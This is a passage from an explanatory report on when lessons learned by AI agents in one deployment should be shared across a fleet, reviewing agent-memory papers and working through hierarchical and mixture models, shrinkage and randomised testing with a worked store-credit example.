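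AppWorld is a single environment, and each app works the same way in every task that uses it. If an agent learns from one episode how the music app divides long playlists into pages, that lesson holds in any later task that involves playlists. So a lesson supported by only one episode isn't necessarily narrow or useless, and a firm that deletes such lessons from a shop's local store is likely to make its agents worse there. A high support count doesn't guarantee that a lesson is good either, since one frequently derived guideline gave harmful advice.

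But the firm can't use the result to decide whether to promote those lessons. In a fleet of two hundred shops, the lessons derived once would mix useful facts about shared software with individual shops' policies and habits. AppWorld has no second shop where those policies would be wrong, so giving the agent everything is less risky there than in the fleet.

### Which error costs more

The choice depends partly on how often a lesson conflicts with local practice. Suppose a lesson raises performance by g in shops where it fits and lowers it by h in shops where it conflicts, and that a fraction p of shops are of the second kind. If all shops handle equally many relevant tasks, the average effect of sharing the lesson with everyone is

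(1 − p)g − ph

This is positive when p is less than g / (g + h). In the earlier store-credit example, the lesson added 15 points in store-credit shops and subtracted 30 in refund shops. Sharing it would raise the fleet's average if fewer than a third of the shops gave refunds.

However, an average can hide an unfair result. If a quarter of the shops gave refunds, the fleet would gain 3.75 points on average, but those fifty shops would each lose 30. They would have good reason to complain, even though the other 150 were doing better.

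None of these experiments estimates p for a real fleet. The researchers chose which tasks, users or benchmarks to pair, and a firm's customers may resemble each other much more or much less than those pairs do. The gains Kim and colleagues report suggest that general working habits in coding rarely conflict, or do little harm when they do. That inference doesn't extend to returns policies, and a firm would have to check its own shops to find out how many differ.

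The second consideration is how much harm a wrong action does. Success rates count every failure equally, but a badly formatted file is much less serious than a customer wrongly denied a refund. If each additional error in a refund shop costs the firm ten times what an additional success elsewhere is worth, h in the example becomes 300. Sharing is then worthwhile only if fewer than about one shop in 21 gives refunds.

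The errors also last for different lengths of time. If the firm withholds a good lesson, each shop's agents may eventually learn it on their own, as in Hu and colleagues' web tasks. A bad shared lesson can keep doing harm until somebody notices and removes it.

Finally, it matters whether the action can be undone. A developer can restore an overwritten C++ file from an earlier version, but it may be impossible to recover money from a customer who received two refunds. Keeping a lesson local also carries risk when the stakes are high, because agents without it can do things that nobody can reverse. Jayaram and colleagues describe an assistant in another IBM product that tried to submit an expense claim before converting the receipt to a suitable format, and so called the submission tool twice. On a later claim, with a lesson from the first, it converted the receipt and submitted once. The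 researchers point out that such repeated calls can create duplicate claims or transactions in finance and insurance. If an employer had kept the lesson from its other agents, they could have made the same mistake.

The harm from sharing a lesson too widely depends on what the lesson is. "Give store credit" can lead an agent to take the wrong action, while "confirm that a write succeeded" only adds a check before the agent reports. In a shop where the check is unnecessary, the agent wastes one tool call. If the lesson adds 5 points where it helps and a wasted call is equivalent to losing half a point, the firm should share the lesson even if it helps in only one shop out of ten.

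## Judging scope from the wording of a lesson

To decide whether a lesson is worth sharing, the firm has to estimate how many of its shops it fits. The method that takes the least effort is to have a model or a fixed program read the lesson and assign its scope when an agent writes it down, before any other shop has tried it. This works even for a lesson that an agent has derived only once.

### Sorting lessons into tiers

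*Why Solve It Twice?* (Kim, Talebirad and Zaïane, 2026) presents HASTE, an agent system for machine-learning contests on the website Kaggle, where entrants train models to make predictions from a dataset and the best entries win medals. Each contest has its own data and scoring, so it resembles a deployment. HASTE keeps its lessons in three tiers. All agents read the global tier, agents working on the same type of data (such as text, images or tables) read the domain tier, and only agents returning to the same contest read the competition tier.

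A model assigns each lesson's tier by reading it. After a contest, the agent writes two to five lessons and proposes a tier for each. A coordinating agent compares them with the lessons already shared, then skips each new lesson, leaves it with its contest, or rewrites it for the domain or global tier. If a new lesson contradicts an old one, the coordinator keeps both and notes when each holds. Its prompt limits promotion to at most half of the lessons and bans contest names, dataset names and exact scores from the rewritten versions. In the prompt's example, a near-perfect score in a contest about cactus photographs becomes general advice that further refinement brings little once a model is close to the maximum, although the evidence comes from only that contest.

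To test the tiers, the researchers froze the store at 159 lessons and ran HASTE on eight contests in three ways. It won medals in all eight when given only the lessons from the matching tiers, and in five when given either all 159 lessons or none.

This supports giving an agent fewer and more relevant lessons, but it is only weak evidence that the model chose the right tiers. The full set was about 145,000 characters long and the tiered sets about 25,000, so length alone could explain the difference. The agent with tiers also had notes from earlier attempts at the same contests, which may have given it an advantage. The researchers ran each condition only once.

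Another comparison left those notes out and used only the global and domain tiers. HASTE had failed to win a medal in 13 of 22 contests. It tried these again with more lessons in the store and won medals in eight of them. That is closer to what a fleet needs, but a second attempt can also succeed by luck. Three of those eight contests were also in the earlier test, and in one of them, on detecting blindness, HASTE won gold without any lessons.

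*Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) uses two tiers of notes, one for lessons about a particular program and one for general lessons that later agents can use. Its agents install and configure 200 programs, from medical imaging tools to business software, so that other agents can practise on them. After each program, the agent records what it tried, what failed and what fixed it. One agent discovered that a web platform made of several services needed a check that they were all ready before its window could open. Later agents ran this check for every web platform, and their work went faster.

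The readiness check spread to a whole class of programs based on one case. This was reasonable because any service can take time to start and an unnecessary check wastes only a moment. Another agent also periodically reads all the program notes and summarises common patterns in the general notes. That agent has more evidence than the wording of a single note, since it can see that the same problem came up in different programs.

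### Replacing details with roles

A lesson full of local detail may still contain a general procedure. Role-level abstraction tries to extract it by replacing each object with the part it plays. Liao and colleagues illustrate this with the kettle from their household example. The robot walks to counter 2, takes kettle 1, fills it at sink 1 and heats it on stove burner 1. Their program turns this record into a shared version:

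| Local record | Shared version |
|---|---|
| Kettle 1 | The target object |
| Counter 2 | Removed |
| Sink 1 | A water source |
| Stove burner 1 | A heating device |
| Fill, move, heat | Kept, in the same order |
| The object can be filled and heated | Kept as a condition |
| The robot's raw observations | Removed |

The program removes counter 2 because the kettle's location matters only in that kitchen. It keeps the condition because without it the procedure would apply to any object, including a book. If the program has no role for an object, the object stays in the lesson, and a later robot must match it before using the lesson. A record with no usable general form stays local.

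Because the program follows fixed rules, it can recognise the same procedure in different rooms. A kitchen record about washing a cloth and putting it on the countertop comes out identical to a bathroom record about washing soap and putting it in the vanity, so the program merges the two. It keeps filling and washing separate, even though both need a water source. The system also shares nothing until enough episodes support it. But someone has to supply the roles for each simulation, which is easier for sinks and stoves than for the full range of things a support agent might encounter.

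Abstraction can keep only the conditions that the record contains. In a real kitchen, the next kettle might be electric. An electric kettle can be filled and heated, and a stove burner is a heating device, so a robot that followed the shared procedure could melt the kettle.

### Keeping what recurs

*Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses repetition to decide which lessons are general. An agent first attempts a set of tasks, such as editing spreadsheets. A model then reads the trajectory of each attempt and proposes a patch, a suggested edit to a shared manual. If the attempt failed, the model can also open the files, compare the output with the correct answer and test a fix. It proposes no patch if it can't explain the failure.

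A model then merges the patches in rounds. If each merge took ten patches, 323 patches would become 33, then four, then one. The researchers tell the model to prefer edits that recur and drop idiosyncratic ones, reasoning that edits proposed independently for different tasks probably reflect something systematic.

In one run with 323 patches, the four dominant procedures each appeared in 16% to 55% of the patches. One was to recalculate formulas after writing to a spreadsheet and read the results back, much like the support fleet's confirmation lesson. Rarer quirks went into separate files that the agent opens only when it needs them.

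These manuals often helped with other tasks. Starting from a manual written at Anthropic, the model Qwen3.5-122B raised its success on new spreadsheet tasks from 48.3% to 69.8%. The revised manual also raised its accuracy on questions about Wikipedia tables from 74.7% to 79.2%, although none of the patches came from such questions. In separate tests, manuals built from one set of documents helped with another set, raising success from 76.9% to 85.3% for extracting data from PDFs and from 72.5% to 88.8% for editing slides.

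But some manuals did not transfer. When the model used only patches from its successful attempts, it gained 18 points on the spreadsheet tasks but lost 10.4 on the Wikipedia questions. Another manual, which a smaller model wrote from its failures, raised the larger model's accuracy on the Wikipedia questions by 57.7 points but lowered one measure of spreadsheet work by 7.7. All of these manuals went through the same kind of merging, so keeping what recurred was not enough to ensure that a manual would help elsewhere.

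The problem is worse for conventions, because they recur constantly where they apply. If all the patches came from a shop that refunds cancellations in store credit, store credit would appear in every cancellation and remain through every round of merging. The same merging might discard a sound lesson about a rare payment failure as idiosyncratic.

### Breaking lessons into smaller pieces

A shorter procedure has fewer steps that can be wrong for a new task. Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026), in *Break It Down, Pass It On*, compared skills drawn from whole tasks with skills drawn from parts of tasks. They tested 11 models on AppWorld, on office work and on data analysis. One agent worked through each task in a single run and wrote one skill at the end, while another divided the task into subtasks and wrote a skill after each. Both used the same prompt for writing skills. The average success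 rates were:

| Skills drawn from | Without skills | Skills as text | Skills as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks | 22.1% | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| Subtasks | 24.8% | 26.7% | 25.3% |

Skills from whole tasks made the agent worse, while skills from subtasks made it slightly better. In one AppWorld task, the agent had to order all the weightlifting benches in an Amazon cart. The code skill from the whole task kept weightlifting benches as the default product. The subtask skills covered logging in, filtering the cart and placing an order, which other tasks also require. Whole-task code skills particularly harmed the model GPT-OSS-120B, whose success rate on AppWorld fell from 27.3% to 1.0%, largely because the agent ran the stored program once and stopped.

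The two agents also worked differently, so the researchers gave the whole-task agent the other agent's skills. It scored 9.9 points higher with these than with its own, on average across two models, so the skills themselves seem to account for much of the difference.

Arithmetic suggests why. If each of three steps suits 80% of tasks, independently of the others, a procedure that contains all three suits only about 51%. In the support fleet, the firm could split a cancellation procedure, sharing "check whether the order has shipped" and keeping "give store credit" in the shop, but splitting it wouldn't show which step is local.

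Feng and colleagues also devised a score that predicts a skill's usefulness from its text and the descriptions of the tasks. It relies on an embedding model, which converts texts into lists of numbers so that a program can measure how similar they are. The score multiplies two quantities:

utility = specificity × abstractness

Specificity is the probability that the skill is at least as similar to its closest task as two random tasks are to each other. Abstractness is exp(H)/N, where N is the number of tasks and H is an entropy that measures how evenly the skill's similarity is spread over them. Abstractness equals 1 when the skill is equally similar to every task.

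To test the score, the researchers split collections of skills at the median score and gave an agent one half at a time. The agent succeeded more often with the higher-scoring half in all six comparisons, by 0.9 to 5.2 percentage points. So the wording of a skill contains some information about how useful it will be.

However, the score measures how many tasks a skill is about, not whether its advice is right for them. "Cancelled orders earn store credit" and "cancelled orders earn a refund" concern the same tasks and would probably score almost the same. There is little reason to tell them apart in a benchmark with one set of rules, but the difference matters in a fleet of shops whose rules vary.

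### What the wording leaves out

If the support firm blocked every lesson that contains a local name, the filter would catch "use server X for order lookups". It would pass "post a summary in the ticket before closing it", because every shop has tickets and summaries, and it would also pass the store-credit lesson. A stricter filter would block good lessons too, since advice about an order system that fifty shops share has to name the system. HASTE's ban covers contests and datasets but not tools, so its domain tier can include advice to use a particular language model for classifying text.

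Replacing details with roles also fails to show that the store-credit lesson is local. "When order 5512 is cancelled after shipping, give store credit" becomes "when an order is cancelled after shipping, give store credit". This removes the order number, which never mattered, but the lesson depends on the shop, which the original sentence didn't mention.

Abstraction can also delete the condition that made a lesson true. For example, an agent might write, "Shop 12's payment system ignores duplicate requests, so resend a refund that times out." A model that removes everything specific to shop 12 may leave only "resend a refund that times out", which could lead agents in other shops to refund a customer twice. A careful rewrite would drop the shop's name but keep the fact about its payment system. HASTE's recommendation for classifying text keeps such a condition, since it recommends a model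 as the best starting point under a 12-hour limit. With more time, a different model might be better.

### What a model already knows

A language model has more information to use than a name filter, because it was trained on text about thousands of other shops. From that text it has learned that returns policies differ and that any payment request can fail. This background knowledge plays the same role as the belief about bags of marbles that Kemp and colleagues' learner had to acquire from examples. A capable model could probably classify the store-credit and confirmation lessons correctly, as most people could. It would help to ask the model whether a well-run shop could do things differently, instead of whether the lesson mentions a name.

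Models can sometimes recognise an arbitrary choice. In the coding study with two login modules, agents that didn't know the team's decision called the choice a tie. But those agents could see both modules. A model that reads only the lesson "log in through the second module" may assume that the team had a technical reason.

The ticket-summary lesson is even harder to judge, because its wording doesn't show why the shop wants summaries. "I can't tell" would be a useful answer, because the firm could then test that lesson before others. HASTE's coordinator can't give that answer and has to skip the lesson, assign it a tier or report a conflict.

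None of these five papers reports how often a model assigns the right scope. Kim, Talebirad and Zaïane acknowledge that HASTE depends on its promotion step and that they have not measured how often it picks the correct tier or detects a genuine conflict.

Even a fairly accurate model could let many local lessons into the shared store. Suppose a fleet collects 1,000 lessons, 700 of them local, and a model classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It would promote 270 general lessons and 70 local ones, so about one in five lessons in the store would be local.

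HASTE suggests checking the promotion step against a set of labelled lessons. But if people write the labels by reading the same sentences as the model, the test will measure only how often the model agrees with them, and people can't tell from the wording how widely the ticket-summary lesson applies either. Trying each lesson in many shops and measuring its effect would give better labels.

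## Hierarchical models that separate shared from local effects

Suppose the support firm tries a lesson in five shops and measures its effect in each. It then has to infer the effect in the other 195 shops from five uncertain measurements. A hierarchical model is a statistical model for data that come in groups, such as episodes from different shops. It estimates how much of the lesson's effect is shared by all the shops and how much varies from shop to shop.

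### Building the model

Comparing every episode in which an agent used a lesson with every episode in which it didn't can give a badly wrong estimate of the lesson's effect. Suppose a lesson has no effect. In a shop with easy requests, agents succeed 90% of the time and use the lesson in 90 of 100 episodes. In a shop with hard requests, they succeed 50% of the time and use it in 10 of 100. Across both shops, agents succeed in 86% of the episodes with the lesson and 54% of those without it. The lesson appears to add 32 percentage points, but only because agents mostly used it where the requests were easy.

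The model avoids this mistake by giving each deployment d its own baseline, a_d:

success rate in d without the lesson = a_d

success rate in d with the lesson = a_d + β + b_d

The shared effect β (beta) is the lesson's average effect over all deployments, and b_d is the amount by which deployment d differs from that average. (This β is unrelated to the one in the marble model.) The effect in deployment d is therefore β + b_d, and the lesson's scope is the set of deployments where that sum is above zero.

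In the standard version of the model, the deviations follow a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation τ (tau). τ measures heterogeneity, the real variation in a lesson's effect between deployments. The confirmation lesson probably has a positive β and a small τ, because it helps by a similar amount nearly everywhere. The store-credit lesson has a large τ.

When each episode ends in success or failure, statisticians usually model the logarithm of the odds of success. This keeps the model from predicting a ten-point gain in a shop where agents already succeed 97% of the time. Percentage points are easier to follow, and they work well enough when baseline success rates are not close to 0% or 100%.

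The effect the firm measures is β + b_d plus chance variation, and the standard error s is the typical size of that variation. If agents succeed about 80% of the time, getting a standard error of 4 points requires roughly 200 episodes with the lesson and 200 without it in the same shop.

### Three ways to combine five shops

Suppose the five measured effects are +12, +10, +11, +9 and −20 points, each with a standard error of 4.

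With no pooling, the firm estimates the lesson's effect in each shop from that shop's episodes alone. This is reasonable for a shop with 400 episodes but little better than guessing for a shop with ten, and it gives no prediction for a shop that hasn't tried the lesson.

With complete pooling, the firm assumes the lesson has the same effect everywhere and averages the five numbers, which gives +4.4 points with a standard error of 4/√5, or 1.8. The average is about two and a half standard errors above zero, so the lesson seems to have a clear benefit and the firm might promote it. But the fifth shop's result is six standard errors below the average. Chance can't plausibly explain such a gap, so the assumption of a single effect must be wrong.

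Partial pooling estimates each deployment's effect from its own data and from the others', and lets the data determine how much weight each gets. The first step is to estimate τ. The measured effects differ partly because the shops differ and partly because of chance. Subtracting the part due to chance leaves the real variation:

τ² = variance of the measured effects − s² = 187.3 − 16 = 171.3

This gives a τ of about 13 points, three times the standard error. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the shops differ no more than expected by chance, and the estimate of τ is zero.

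The second step is to move each shop's measured effect towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage:

estimate for d = w × (measured effect in d) + (1 − w) × (average effect)

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here w is 171.3/187.3, or 0.91, so each shop's estimate is weighted 91% on its own result and 9% on the average. The fifth shop's estimate shrinks only from −20 to about −18.

| Shop | No pooling | Complete pooling | Partial pooling |
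|---|---|---|---|
| A | +12 | +4.4 | +11.4 |
| B | +10 | +4.4 | +9.5 |
| C | +11 | +4.4 | +10.4 |
| D | +9 | +4.4 | +8.6 |
| E | −20 | +4.4 | −17.9 |

Shrinkage could be much stronger for a different lesson. If τ were 2 and the standard error still 4, w would be 0.2. A shop with a measured effect of zero, in a fleet averaging +10, would get an estimate of +8. Its low result would most likely be due to chance, because shops hardly differ on such a lesson.

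Kemp and colleagues' formula for the bags of marbles is also a form of partial pooling. It gives the new bag's own draws a weight of n/(α + n) and gives the remaining weight to the average of the other bags. A small α corresponds to a large τ, since in both cases the groups differ so much that each group's estimate should depend mostly on its own data.

### Predicting the next shop

For the decision about promotion, the estimates for shops A to E matter less than the prediction for a shop that hasn't tried the lesson. The best single guess is still +4.4 points, but its uncertainty depends on what the firm wants to know:

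| Question | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| What was the average effect in these five shops? | +4.4 | 1.8 |
| What is the average effect in all shops like these? | +4.4 | 6.1 |
| What will the effect be in one new shop? | +4.4 | 14.5 |

Complete pooling gives the correct answer to the first question, but using that answer for the others is a mistake. The five shops are a small sample of a varied fleet, so the standard error of the fleet's average is √((τ² + s²)/5), or 6.1. The effect in one new shop also varies around that average, so the standard error for predicting that effect is √(171.3 + 37.5), or 14.5.

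The chance that the lesson helps in a new shop is the share of this last bell curve above zero, about 62%. That is only slightly better than even, although the same data seemed to show a clear benefit.

More episodes in the same five shops would barely change the standard error of the fleet's average. That error comes from the differences between shops, so it would stay at 6.1 even if the firm measured those five effects perfectly and got the same numbers. Spreading the same number of episodes over fifty shops would lower it to about 2.6, although each shop's own effect would then be much less certain.

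### When shops fall into camps

A bell curve describes differences of degree, such as how often payment requests time out in each shop, but it describes conventions badly. For example, shops give either store credit or refunds for a cancelled order, and few, if any, do something in between.

In the example, four shops gained between 9 and 12 points and one lost 20. The bell curve gives a 22% chance that the next shop will gain between 0 and 8 points, a range that contains none of the five results. It also gives a 14% chance of a gain above 20 points, though no shop gained more than 12. The curve has to be wide to cover shop E's loss, and because it is symmetrical, it is equally wide on the other side.

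A mixture model replaces the single bell curve with several narrower ones. Each deployment belongs to one group, each group has its own average effect, and the model estimates both the groups' sizes and their effects. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are two groups, with effects of +10.5 and −20. If the firm initially considers every possible split between them equally likely, then after seeing four shops from the first group and one from the second, it should expect (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 71%, of shops to belong to the first.

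This is close to the bell curve's 62%, but it leads to different advice. Under the bell curve, the lesson looks like a gamble with a small average gain, whereas under the mixture it looks good for most shops and bad for the rest, so it would be worth finding out which kind each shop is before sharing it.

The mixture also makes better use of a small amount of data from a new shop. Suppose a sixth shop runs about 22 episodes with the lesson and another 22 without it, and measures an effect of −20 with a standard error of 12. Under the bell curve, partial pooling moves this estimate a little less than halfway back towards the average, to about −9. Under the mixture, there is a 91% chance that the shop belongs to the second camp, where the effect is −20, because a result of −20 would be very unlikely in the first camp.

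The mixture can also show how risky it would be to share the lesson with every shop. By the earlier formula, g/(g + h), sharing a lesson that adds 10.5 points in some shops and subtracts 20 in others raises the fleet's average only if it hurts fewer than 34% of shops. The firm's best estimate is 29%, but with only five shops, there is about a one-in-three chance that the true figure is above 34%.

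These figures depend heavily on a single shop. A shop with a large loss could belong to a camp, or it could have its own problem, such as a faulty order system. The firm would need several shops from each camp to estimate the camps' effects or to be confident that there are only two camps. A mixture can also sort shops without showing why they differ, though people can often guess the reason from which shops are grouped together. *FedWorld* similarly groups deployments into clusters in its shared store.

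### Are the tested shops like the others?

The prediction for a new shop assumes that the shops are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing any results, the firm has no reason to expect the lesson to work better in one than in another. The labels "A" to "E" and "next" then carry no information about how well the lesson will work, so the firm can use results from the first five shops to predict the sixth.

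Real fleets often break this assumption. A firm may try new lessons first with customers who volunteer, and those customers may have simpler policies or better software than the rest. If the five shops all sell clothes and the sixth is a pharmacy, the firm already has a reason to expect the sixth to differ. A better model would include industry and assume only that shops within the same industry are exchangeable. Shops can also be too closely connected. Four shops in one franchise that follow the same manual provide much less evidence than four unrelated shops.

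### Learning about variation from few shops

Five deployments are enough to show that τ isn't zero in the example, but too few to estimate its size precisely. If the bell curve is right, a 95% interval for τ runs from about 7 to 39 points. The chance that the lesson helps in a new shop falls from 71% at the low end of that range to 54% at the high end.

With few shops, the estimate of τ can also be too low, which makes the model overconfident. If the firm had stopped after the first four shops, their effects of +12, +10, +11 and +9 would have differed by less than chance usually produces, so the formula would have given a τ of zero. The average would have been +10.5 with a standard error of 2, and the model would have predicted a benefit in the next shop with near certainty. But shop E, which was not in that sample, would have lost 20 points. A τ of zero from a handful of shops therefore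 doesn't show that all shops agree.

The problem is even worse for most lessons, because they come from one shop, and a single deployment provides no information about τ. But the firm can use an estimate of τ from similar lessons, which is a quantitative version of an overhypothesis.

Suppose an agent derives two new lessons in one shop, one about a returns policy and one about a search tool, and each has a measured effect of +12 with a standard error of 4. Earlier lessons of both types had no effect on average. The effects of earlier policy lessons varied by 13 points between shops, while their fleet-wide averages differed by only 3. The effects of earlier tool lessons varied by only 2 points between shops, while their fleet-wide averages differed by 8, because some tool lessons are useful everywhere and others are useless everywhere.

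The model then predicts an effect of about half a point for the policy lesson in another shop, with a 52% chance that it helps. It predicts an effect of about 9 points for the tool lesson, with a 98% chance that it helps. The two measurements are identical, so the predictions differ only because of what the fleet has learned about each type of lesson.

A language model could read the lesson and judge which type it belongs to, giving a starting estimate that later measurements can correct. A lesson about a refund tool that enforces the shop's own policy might fit either type, and the choice would matter a great deal until more shops had tried the lesson.

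### Withholding lessons at random

The model needs episodes with and without the lesson in the same deployment, but ordinary records rarely allow a fair comparison. An agent usually retrieves a lesson because the task seems to call for it, so the tasks with the lesson differ from those without it. It may also retrieve several lessons at once, so that a useless one gets credit for successes that another produced.

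Deciding by coin flip whether the agent receives a lesson solves both problems. Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2026) built this into TrackRL, a system described in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. TrackRL trains a small model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks repeatedly and its weights change to favour the attempts that succeed. Meanwhile, a second model writes skills based on the failures.

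During training, the small model attempts each task eight times. Whenever TrackRL selects a skill for an attempt, a coin flip determines whether the model receives it. Each skill gets its own flip, so the other skills are equally likely to be present in attempts with and without it. Some attempts deliberately receive no skills. TrackRL then compares the success rates on that task with and without the skill. If three of the four attempts with the skill succeed and one of the four without it succeeds, the difference is +50 percentage points.

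One such comparison is extremely noisy, so TrackRL averages the differences over many tasks. If n₁ attempts had the skill and n₀ did not, the comparison gets a weight of n₁n₀/(n₁ + n₀). With eight attempts, an even split has a weight of 2 and a seven-to-one split has 0.875. Older comparisons lose 2% of their weight at each training step, because the model is changing and may no longer need the skill. After at least ten comparisons, TrackRL removes a skill if its average effect plus two standard errors is below zero.

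In one run, TrackRL removed a skill with an estimated effect of −11 points and kept another whose estimate was +7 points after 310 comparisons. The most extreme estimates tended to come from skills with few comparisons, and estimates moved towards zero as evidence accumulated. A firm that ranked its lessons by measured effect would therefore find many of the least tested ones at the top and bottom of the list, unless it used shrinkage to correct the estimates.

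Flipping a separate coin for each skill seems to matter. Zhu and colleagues also trained a version that gave or withheld all the selected skills together, so it could measure only their joint effect. On 128 simulated household tasks in familiar rooms, this version succeeded 61.7% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the full system and 58.6% for a model trained without skills.

TrackRL keeps one estimate per skill, which amounts to complete pooling across tasks. A skill that adds ten points on half of the tasks and subtracts ten on the other half would get an estimate near zero, just like a skill that does nothing. A fleet could measure scope by using the same coin flips, recording the shop with each comparison, and fitting the model with a separate effect for each shop.

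Randomisation is harder in live deployments. A training system can attempt one task eight times, but a customer asks for a cancellation only once, so the firm has to compare different requests. Random assignment keeps that comparison fair on average, but differences between requests add noise.

Testing can also harm customers. Withholding a good lesson lets agents make avoidable mistakes, and trying the store-credit lesson in a refund shop means giving some customers wrong answers. The firm can limit the avoidable mistakes by withholding a lesson from only 10% of episodes, but it then needs about 2.8 times as many episodes for the same precision as an even split. For a lesson that prevents duplicate payments, or one that might cause them, randomizing in a simulated copy of the shop would be safer.

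### What agent researchers have pooled

Several recent agent systems and studies use parts of this statistical approach, but they group their data by skill, task or training run instead of by deployment.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-Agent*, estimate how reliably an agent succeeds when it uses each skill. With S successes in n attempts, the basic estimate is

(S + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the average of a Beta posterior, a distribution that describes what the agent should believe about the success rate after seeing the results. One success in one attempt gives 67% instead of 100%. The formula pulls every skill's estimate towards a fixed 50%, regardless of how other skills or other places performed.

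Wu and colleagues calculate that after one attempt, the estimate has a smaller average squared error than the raw success rate if the true rate is between about 9% and 91%, so the raw rate is better for a skill that almost always works. With a lot of data, the range narrows to between 15% and 85%, though by then the two estimates are nearly the same.

They also compared the two methods on 40 financial reasoning tasks. With their own agent framework, the Bayesian version solved 28 tasks with each of two DeepSeek models, while the version with raw success rates solved 15 and 18. The results were much closer with another framework, where both versions solved 21 tasks with one model, and the Bayesian version solved 26 against 23 with the other. Part of the larger gap may be because the runs with raw rates often stopped before producing a valid answer.

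*Bayesian-Agent* doesn't compare attempts that used a skill with attempts that lacked it, so it can't measure the skill's effect. A skill that agents use only on easy tasks will look reliable. The method also assumes that attempts with the same skill on the same kind of task are exchangeable. If half of a fleet's cancellations came from refund shops, the store-credit lesson would get a middling score that described neither kind of shop. The system can split a skill into narrower ones, but it decides when to split by counting the contexts in which agents used the skill, without checking whether success differed between them.

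Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSteer*, apply shrinkage at several levels, but to baselines. Their system organises teams of agents and needs to know how often a standard team would solve each task. It pulls the success rate for a task towards the average for its category, and the category's average towards the average for all tasks. In its simplest form, the calculation is

category estimate = (category successes + 2 × overall rate) / (category attempts + 2)

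task estimate = (task successes + 0.5 × category estimate) / (task attempts + 0.5)

If the overall rate is 50% and teams succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts in a category, the category estimate is 75%. A task in that category starts at 75% and falls to 25% after one failure. The number 2 sets how strongly the category estimate is pulled toward the overall rate, and 0.5 sets how strongly the task estimate is pulled toward the category estimate. The designers chose both numbers in advance, whereas partial pooling would estimate the strength of the pull from how much tasks differ.

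*EvoSteer* measures the effects of skills in a separate step. It runs pairs of attempts at the same task, one with a new skill and one without, and counts how often each side wins. It accepts the skill once the wins outnumber the losses by more than chance would explain. This gives one result for a whole family of tasks, so 80 wins and 20 losses could come from a skill that helps a little on every task or from one that reliably causes failures on a fifth of them.

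The results suggest that effects differ between kinds of work. When Zhang and colleagues accepted every proposed skill, scores rose by 2.8 points on average across six benchmarks but fell on medical questions and competition mathematics. When they accepted only the skills that had passed the test, scores rose on all six benchmarks, by 6.0 points on average.

In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) estimate the strength of shrinkage from the data, a method known as empirical Bayes. They argue that systems which improve their own skills stall because they can't tell good changes from bad ones. To test this, they had a model write 100 skills and ran each one 16 times on each of ten command-line tasks. For every task, they estimated how much the skills' true success rates differed and shrank each skill's measured rate accordingly.

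Suppose the average success rate on a task is 50% and one skill succeeds in 12 of 16 attempts, or 75%. If skills differ a lot, a hierarchical model might estimate that skill's true success rate at 62.5%. If they hardly differ, the estimate falls to about 53%, because a few skills out of 100 would be expected to do this well by luck.

Much of the apparent difference between skills was due to luck. Choosing the best skill for each task raised the estimated success rate from 49.2% to 61.8%. But when Zeng and colleagues simulated 100 equally good skills and analysed them the same way, the best ones still appeared to reach 58.4%. Real differences therefore accounted for about 3.4 points of the gain.

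The same caution applies to the skill with the best average over all ten tasks, 8.3 points above the mean. Each skill's average had a standard error of up to 4 points. The best of 100 equally good skills would typically score about two and a half standard errors above the mean, so luck could explain the entire lead. Fleets will face this problem whenever they pick the most successful lessons from a long list.

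These estimates describe how different skills vary on one task. A fleet needs an estimate of how one lesson varies across deployments, which would require the same calculation with the rows and columns of the data swapped. *The Resolution Hypothesis* also uses the formula for τ from the five-shop example to measure how much the results of one improvement method vary between independent runs. Across methods, models and benchmarks, that τ ranged from 0 to 12.3 points.

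*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) comes closest to the model in this section. The study tested AI-written skills for four stages of data work, such as cleaning tables and writing database queries, on 56 tasks with nine model configurations. It used a mixed-effects model, which is another name for this kind of hierarchical model, and gave each task and each AI model its own baseline. But it has a single effect for each version of the skills, with no term like b_d to let that effect vary.

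The estimated effect of the complete skills was −0.8 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect appeared to vary by stage, with success falling from 57.1% to 50.8% in data preparation and rising from 88.9% to 91.3% in database queries. In one data-preparation task, the user asked for missing ages to be replaced with the median, but the skill included one reasonable convention for missing data, copying the previous value, as a general rule. The model followed the skill and failed.

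Each stage had its own skill and only 14 tasks, so these differences may come from the skills, the kind of work or chance. An analysis with a varying effect could have estimated how much of the differences was due to chance. Huang instead checked whether groups of models responded differently and found no reliable pattern.

None of these five agent papers estimates a separate effect for each lesson in each deployment, although together they contain most of the parts needed to do so. TrackRL provides the randomised comparisons, *The Resolution Hypothesis* estimates the amount of shrinkage from data, and Huang models the baselines. The five papers lack data in which many real deployments try the same lessons and each record keeps the deployment's name.

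### Local and global lessons in software engineering

Software engineering researchers faced a similar choice well before AI agents began to write lessons. They had records from many projects and wanted to predict which parts of a program were likely to contain defects and how much work a project would take. Menzies, Butcher and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *Local vs Global Models for Effort Estimation and Defect Prediction* that studies of such records often disagreed about which action worked best. They attributed the disagreement to heterogeneous data, with many local regions whose properties differed markedly from those of the whole.

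In a later study, *Local versus Global Lessons for Defect Prediction and Effort Estimation*, Menzies, Butcher and colleagues (2013) asked whether lessons should be global or local. They used a program to derive rules from a public collection of project data in three ways: from all the data, from single projects, and from clusters of similar records. The first two correspond to complete pooling and no pooling. The third resembles a mixture model, since a cluster can include records from several projects.

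In *Think locally, act globally*, Bettenburg, Nagappan and Hassan (2012) found that trends from global models were too general for practical recommendations, while local models produced many trends that each held for only part of the data. They recommended global models that take local characteristics into account, which is close to partial pooling.

In *Global vs. local models for cross-project defect prediction*, Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski describe predictions of one project's defects from other projects' data as still unsatisfactory despite considerable research, and name heterogeneity as the main problem. They had to work with whatever past projects had recorded. A firm that runs its own fleet can choose which shops try a lesson and which episodes go without it, so it can collect the comparisons that the older datasets lacked.

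## Requiring replication before a lesson is promoted

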